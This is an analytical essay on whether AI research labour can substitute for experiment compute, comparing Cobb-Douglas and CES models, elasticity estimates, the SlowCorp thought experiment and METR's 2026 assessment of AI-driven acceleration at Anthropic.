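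### Exponents without a ceiling

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research prefers a formula in which the pace of algorithmic progress is

(speed of the staff)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas function, and it is the special case of CES where ρ is zero. With fixed compute, staff who work ten times as fast make progress 3.5 times as fast, and speeding them up further can raise the rate of progress without limit. The exponents add up to one because speeding up both the staff and the experiments tenfold should speed up progress tenfold.

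Forecasters estimate these exponents partly by guessing what would happen if a laboratory lost compute. If cutting compute to a tenth would make researchers 2.5 times slower, the compute exponent is log₁₀ 2.5, or 0.4. Greenblatt considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which puts the benefit of a tenfold speed-up between 2 and 5 times. He proposes the formula only for increases of less than about 30 times.

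The exponent of 0.55 applies to faster workers, and he stresses that adding workers helps much less. A rough correction for this parallelization penalty treats N times as many workers as the original number working √N times as fast. The labour exponent for headcount is then 0.275, so ten times the staff raises the pace only 1.9 times. Tripling the pace would take 54 times as many people, or the same people working 7.4 times as fast. The square root is a guess, and some forecasters use an exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.5, which makes additional workers count for even less.

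Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that fully automating AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It bases this on surveys, a list of specific things automated researchers could do, and a simple Cobb-Douglas model. The estimate includes changes in researchers' speed and skill as well as their number, so increasing the number alone should help less.

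At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves labour out entirely. It assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, E is experiment compute, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In this model a thousand extra researchers change nothing. The paper adopts it because it is plausible and simplifies the forecast, so it is a statement of the compute-only view and provides no evidence for it.

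### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies respond to prices. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If compute becomes cheaper relative to labour, a cost-conscious company will use more compute per employee, and the increase will be larger if the two are easy to exchange. In the CES model,

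ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage/price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to labour. With an elasticity of 1, the company would use twice as much of it per employee, and with an elasticity of zero it would change nothing.

Their estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that is right, labour is a good substitute for compute, and there is no ceiling.

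Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier runs a company could carry out, which they assumed was proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of near-frontier runs rises with them.

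An invented company shows how the same purchases can support both answers.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, at constant wages | 100 | 100 |
| Price of a unit of compute | $1 | $0.50 |
| Research compute | 100 units | 1,000 units |
| Compute for one near-frontier run | 10 units | 100 units |
| Price of one near-frontier run | $10 | $50 |
| Near-frontier runs | 10 | 10 |

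The price of raw compute halved and the company used ten times as much per researcher, which implies an elasticity of 3.3 measured in raw compute. But the price of a near-frontier run rose fivefold and the company still bought one run for every ten researchers, so the elasticity measured in runs is zero. At the real companies, too, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

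The near-frontier estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier runs constant. Their calculation also controls for training compute, so headcount is the only part of the ratio left to vary. An estimate near zero therefore shows mainly that headcount hardly responded to relative prices after controlling for training compute. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time.

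Other problems affect both versions. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The method also assumes that companies could buy as much compute as they wanted at the rental price, which is doubtful when chips are scarce. Whitfill and Wu do offer one argument against the raw-compute version, which is that controlling for training compute shouldn't have changed the result if that version were correct. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with other economists, calls their findings inconclusive.

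### How low could the ceiling be?

Epoch AI has argued that labour and experiments are probably complements, because inputs often are in other parts of the economy. It cited Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. It concluded that, if labour and experiments are complements in this way, a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. It said it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

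An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, so with equal weights the maximum pace is about 6 times today's. Forethought says economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum anywhere from about 2 to about 100 times today's pace.

Forethought thinks most of these ceilings are too low. Studies of ordinary industries usually measure what happens within a year or so, and studies over longer periods find that labour replaces capital more easily. One explanation is that firms need time to invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. A factory might take decades to reorganise its work, but fast automated researchers might do it in days or weeks. The studies also compare places with different numbers of workers, whereas an AI laboratory could have smarter workers. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would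 be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one.

These objections apply more strongly to making researchers better and faster than to adding more of them. Reorganisation might help the thousandth researcher too, but only if the laboratory finds enough useful work that needs little compute.

Forethought also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, and one below 30 doubtful, because abundant labour could do so much to improve experiments and code. It therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is a reasonable way to express a judgement. But it can't settle the dispute, since the two sides disagree about how high the ceiling is, and sceptics can accept a low one.

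There is also no good evidence that the elasticity stays constant over such large changes. According to Forethought, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold in the studies. Over that range, different values of ρ give almost the same result. Doubling labour at fixed compute multiplies the pace by 1.41 if ρ is 0, by 1.40 if it is −0.2 and by 1.38 if it is −0.4. But as labour keeps growing, the pace has no ceiling if ρ is 0, while it can reach at most 32 times its original level if ρ is −0.2 and about 6 times if ρ is −0.4. An estimate made from small changes could therefore fit the data well and still be useless for predicting the effect of a thousandfold increase.

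Misjudging the starting point can also make the benefit of adding researchers look too limited. If Bob were the world's only AI researcher, slow but equipped with today's chips, he could assume equal weights for labour and compute and a ρ of −0.5, and conclude that billions of brilliant colleagues would make progress at most four times as fast. Today's laboratories, with thousands of researchers, surely progress far more than four times as fast as Bob would. His mistake would be to weight labour and compute equally when labour was much scarcer.

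If equal weights and a ρ of −0.2 are correct for a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, the same function gives a lone researcher about 1 percent of that laboratory's pace. The ceiling is then 32 times the laboratory's pace but about 3,000 times the lone researcher's. Anyone who quotes a ceiling for AI research therefore has to show that the weights are right today, which is a separate question from the elasticity.

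### The slow corporation

A well-known thought experiment tries to avoid choosing a formula. It compares three imaginary companies that each have 10 million chip-years of H100 compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of today's leading laboratories | Typical mix after rapid hiring | Level of the world's best 100 |
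| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so a calendar year feels like 50 years to them and their chips seem 50 times slower. SlowCorp represents the opposite change.

SlowCorp would presumably achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp would in a year. Proponents of the argument guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect automation to speed up progress by at least ten times, with a best guess of twenty. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why adding labour would matter so much less than removing it.

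One reply is that SlowCorp is a misleading comparison. Today's methods suit today's ratio of staff to chips, and researchers have had no reason to learn how to use 625,000 chips each. Many training runs would take longer than SlowCorp's single week. A company that had always worked under such conditions would have automated its searches for good settings and designed its training runs to finish in a day. If that company would do much better than SlowCorp, the tenfold figure is partly due to the sudden change in conditions, and the case for a tenfold gain from automation is weaker.

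Another reply is that more thinking stops helping once a laboratory has done all the useful theory and found the best possible experiments. Proponents answer that this limit may be far above today's level. A civilisation of researchers who think 50 times more slowly than humans could make the same argument, and it would be wrong about what human researchers could add. This answer shifts the burden of proof, but it gives no estimate of where the limit is.

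If AutomatedCorp ran a thousand research groups in parallel, they might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and managing them would get harder as their number grew. One critic who raised this objection thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one.

The thought experiment supports faster work much more than additional staff. If Greenblatt's exponents hold beyond the range he proposed, working 50 times as fast multiplies the pace of progress by 8.6. Having 50 times as many staff multiplies it by only 2.9, after the square-root penalty. Together they multiply it by 25, before any benefit from better staff.

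### Randomizing labour and compute

An experiment could replace the guesses in these arguments with measurements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that laboratories give teams random amounts of research labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. Random assignment would remove a basic problem with company records, where the most promising projects tend to get both more people and more chips.

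The paper acknowledges that this would be expensive and suggests using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. If labour and compute are complements, doubling both should increase progress by more than the product of the two separate effects.

But doubling is too small a change for this purpose. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, doubling either input alone multiplies the pace by 1.40. The two effects multiply to 1.95, while doubling both inputs together gives 2, and no manager's guess is accurate enough to detect that difference. A hundredfold increase in labour would be much more informative. It would multiply the pace by 10 if ρ is 0, by 6.0 if it is −0.2 and by 3.9 if it is −0.4. A laboratory can't give a team a hundred times as many people,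 but it could give the team a hundred times as many agents. It could also cut another team's compute to a hundredth, which changes the ratio of labour to compute by the same amount.

Such a trial would have to last long enough for teams to adapt, because a team that suddenly lost its chips would behave like SlowCorp. The laboratory would also need a common measure of progress and a way to stop teams from using one another's results. Small teams couldn't test the near-frontier version unless the laboratory gave some of them very large runs.

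How easily labour can replace experiment compute also affects forecasts of AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that progress would keep accelerating, without more people or chips, if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Its rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, and rising. The harder it is to replace experiment compute with labour, the sooner that figure will fall as AI labour becomes abundant.

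### The thousandth researcher

These positions imply very different outcomes for a laboratory that grows from 100 to 1,000 researchers without adding chips. The table sets the pace with 100 researchers to 1 and uses equal weights in the CES functions. The last column shows how much the thousandth researcher adds, as a percentage of that original pace. For comparison, the first hundred added an average of 1 percent each.

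| Position | Pace with 1,000 researchers | Added by the thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| Only experiment compute matters | 1 | 0 |
| Near-frontier runs limit progress (elasticity of zero) | 1 | 0 |
| Surplus ideas, no foresight | 1 | 0 |
| Greenblatt's exponents with a square-root penalty | 1.9 | 0.05% |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 (manufacturing) | 2.4 | 0.07% |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 2.8 | 0.11% |
| Greenblatt's exponents, if more staff were as good as faster staff | 3.5 | 0.20% |
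| Surplus ideas, perfect foresight | 4.4 | 0.12% |
| CES with Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute elasticity | 4.6 | 0.37% |

On most of the positions, the thousandth researcher contributes about an eighth of that average or less. The main exception is the raw-compute elasticity, which comes from years when no company had close to a thousand agents for every hundred people. The other more optimistic figures depend on perfect foresight or on treating extra staff as faster staff, and an ordinary increase in headcount provides neither foresight nor speed.

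All of these figures assume that the new researcher uses no chips. If the researcher is an agent, its inference can turn a small gain into a loss. In the earlier example, each agent used 8.4 of the laboratory's 10,000 weekly GPU-hours just to operate. If the pace is proportional to N^0.55 × (B − aN)^0.45, where a is each agent's inference compute, the best number of agents is

N = 0.55 × B/a

or about 655. A laboratory that ran a thousand agents would progress about a fifth more slowly than one with 655, because it would have only 1,600 GPU-hours left for experiments instead of 4,500. With the square-root penalty, the best number is about 450. If each chip could serve two hundred agents instead of twenty, both numbers would be ten times higher, and the thousandth agent would be worth running.

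## What evidence from inside laboratories shows

Formulas for the value of an extra researcher depend on numbers that AI companies mostly don't publish. The closest public look at them comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. The assessment gives a fairly clear estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but has much less information about whether a shortage of experiment compute is holding the research back.

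### What METR could see

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post that quotes the assessment at length (RSI is recursive self-improvement), lists the data METR received. They included benchmark scores for unreleased models, headcount, training compute, the history of algorithmic efficiency, and spending on inference for agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered a wide range of topics but excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

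Anthropic also had the right to redact anything non-public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR concedes that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

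Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the parts of the assessment that bear most directly on experiment compute. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis of its pace of progress "in the coming weeks".

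### Twice the pace

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and the redacted evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

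METR's estimate depends heavily on newer, unreleased models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Including them makes it higher than Anthropic's own estimate of 1.7, published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and that its rate was otherwise unchanged.

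METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look like an acceleration. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks.

METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the contributions multiply, AI alone sped up research by a factor of 1.9^0.8, or about 1.7. That is compatible with Anthropic's August Risk Report, which according to Benzinga (2026) said that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

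### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains.

| Period | What the figure measures | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Output with Mythos Preview, median estimate of 130 employees | 4 times |
| April to June 2026 | Code produced per developer, compared with the years before coding agents | 8 times |
| A few months before October 2026 | Self-reported productivity with Mythos 5 | about 6 times |
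| October 2026 | Self-reported productivity with the most capable internal model | about 12 times |

The figure for code isn't self-reported, but Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The Decoder reports that the company also thought the true gain in March was a bit below four. The October figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, and METR considers it very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

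Such reports can be very wrong. In a much-cited trial in spring 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks chosen by 16 experienced software developers. The developers thought the tools had made them 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer, according to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust a number given in a chat poll.

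More careful surveys have problems too. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Another survey, summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR gives reasons to doubt even those. Value is a more useful measure here than speed, because a researcher with cheap agents will also give them many tasks that weren't worth doing before.

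### Several explanations for the same gap

A shortage of chips could explain why a twelvefold gain in productivity came with only a twofold gain in progress, but it isn't the only possible explanation. With too few chips, employees could write code and plan experiments twelve times as fast and still wait as long as before for results.

| Assumption | Predicted speed-up in progress |
|---|---|
| Staff are 12 times as fast, fixed experiment compute, Greenblatt's exponents | 3.9 |
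| Staff are 12 times as fast, fixed experiment compute, CES with ρ = −0.4 | 2.6 |
| Staff are 12 times as fast, fixed experiment compute, CES with ρ = −1 | 1.85 |
| AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest | 1.85 |
| Staff are really 3.2 times as fast, fixed experiment compute, Greenblatt's exponents | 1.9 |

The CES rows use equal weights for labour and compute. With a ρ of −1, the formula is

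1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85

and the formula for a job in which AI speeds up only half the work is exactly the same. In the first case, the slow half is waiting for chips. In the second, it could be meetings, reading, or deciding what to try next, and more chips wouldn't help at all. The overall pace can't distinguish between them.

Exaggeration by the staff who reported a factor of twelve would explain the gap between their figure and METR's 1.9 just as well. Redwood Research defines a true fourfold acceleration of labour as AI help worth as much as having every technical employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Few people answering a poll would apply such a strict test. If the staff were really 3.2 times as fast by that standard, Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute would give METR's 1.9.

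The comparison also mixes two periods. The twelvefold figure describes October 2026, while the 1.9 figure covers the whole year since October 2025. The fourfold estimate from March is closer to the middle of that year, and using it with the same exponents and fixed compute gives a predicted speed-up of 2.1. This removes most of the gap without assuming exaggeration or an especially severe chip shortage.

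Estimates that don't rely on self-reports are lower, but they vary. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. With fixed compute and Greenblatt's exponents, a doubling would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.5. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's assessment, estimated a speed-up of 1.6 times in engineering but only about 1.15 times in overall AI progress.

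### What METR says about experiment compute

METR writes that it "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" that would prevent further progress in capabilities over the next 12 months. It names algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data as possible limits. METR says its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and adds, "we are not confident in our current assessment".

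This is evidence against the strictest view, in which labour can't replace compute at all and progress would stall once the chips were fully used. It doesn't show that experiment compute is plentiful, because a laboratory can keep making progress while its researchers wait days for chips, and even if another hundred agents would add very little. To judge how scarce compute is, an outsider would need to know how much more progress Anthropic would make with more chips and the same staff, which the published findings don't include.

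METR is also confident that the acceleration wasn't due to faster growth in training compute. Training compute could still have grown quickly, as long as it grew no faster than before. The claim also doesn't rule out that Anthropic shifted more chips to experiments, which would let its researchers test more ideas at once without making each test smaller.

### Chips bought because of AI

If Anthropic did give its researchers more chips, the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR credits to AI may include an indirect effect of AI. When researchers become more productive, each chip contributes more, which gives the company a reason to buy more compute for experiments. Some of the progress credited to AI would then come from the additional chips. Multiplying the 80 percent by 0.55, Greenblatt's exponent for labour, would leave 44 percent as AI's direct share.

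A simple model shows when that multiplication is correct. Suppose AI makes each of L researchers a times as productive, the company has K units of experiment compute, and a unit of progress is worth V. If each unit of compute has a constant price p, the company chooses K to maximise

V × (aL)^0.55 × K^0.45 − pK

It keeps buying until the last unit adds exactly as much value as it costs, which happens at

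K = aL × (0.45V/p)^(1/0.55)

So when productivity doubles, the company doubles its experiment compute. The pace of progress then also doubles, because it rises by a factor of 2^0.55 × 2^0.45. On a logarithmic scale, 55 percent of that gain comes directly from the more productive researchers and 45 percent from the chips bought in response. If METR's 80 percent includes both, the direct part is 44 percent.

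The direct share of AI's contribution depends heavily on the assumption that compute has a constant price. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the company buys fewer, and more of the gain comes directly from the researchers. If the cost of one more unit of compute is proportional to K^e, the direct share is (0.55 + e)/(1 + e). When the cost is constant, e is zero and the share is 0.55.

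| When experiment compute doubles, the cost of one more unit | Experiment compute after productivity doubles | Share of the acceleration that comes directly from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same (e = 0) | 2 times | 44% |
| Rises by 41% (e = 0.5) | 1.4 times | 56% |
| Doubles (e = 1) | 1.3 times | 62% |
| Rises without limit | unchanged | 80% |

A constant cost is more believable over several years than over several months. In the short run, a laboratory has to take chips from its own customers, which means giving up revenue, or outbid other companies. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. With demand that strong, the cost of moving another chip to research was probably rising during the period METR studied. If so, 44 percent is too low, though the model can't be used to tell by how much.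 The exponents are also partly guesses, and a labour exponent of 0.7 would give 56 percent even at a constant cost.

The 80 and 44 percent figures can both be right because they measure different things. If Anthropic bought chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused the extra progress from those chips, and a forecast for a company that can keep buying chips should include it. A laboratory that can't buy more chips gets only the direct effect. In the constant-price model, AI's contribution would have been about 1.3 instead of about 1.7 if experiment compute had stayed fixed.

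### A growing supply of chips

Anthropic's chip supply has been growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 and that Anthropic's is probably growing even faster. By Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling experiment compute would make progress about 1.9 times as fast without any help from AI, which is as large as the whole acceleration METR measured. But compute was also growing quickly before October 2025, and METR's baseline shows a steady rate of progress over that period. Presumably new ideas were also getting harder to find, which cancelled out much of the benefit. Unless someone can measure both effects, the rise in benchmark scores doesn't show what more productive researchers would achieve with the same chips.

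A laboratory with a growing chip supply does not show what happens under a fixed budget. A useful test would need monthly figures for the GPU-hours spent on experiments, excluding final training runs and the agents' own inference. It would also need the number and size of the experiments, their time in the queue, and how many of their results held up at a larger scale. If experiment compute is the limit, adding agents should lengthen the queue or shrink the experiments, and produce few additional results that hold up. The agents should produce more such results, from experiments of the same size, if chips are still plentiful.

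Some of these records probably exist already. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic proposed in September that AI companies track how much compute they devote to AI R&D. Mint reports that in one week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work. A company that can sort its chip use by purpose could probably also count experiments separately. Total R&D compute wouldn't be enough, since a large final run could offset a cut in experiments.

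Sudden shortages, like those at Google in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025, would be even more informative. A laboratory could compare teams that lost chips with similar teams that kept theirs, as long as it hadn't taken the chips from its weakest projects. The cut would have to be deep to distinguish between the competing predictions. If a team kept the same staff and agents but only a tenth of its experiment compute, its pace would fall to 35 percent of the previous level under Greenblatt's exponents, 18 percent under the CES function with equal weights and a ρ of −1, and 10 percent if only experiment compute matters.
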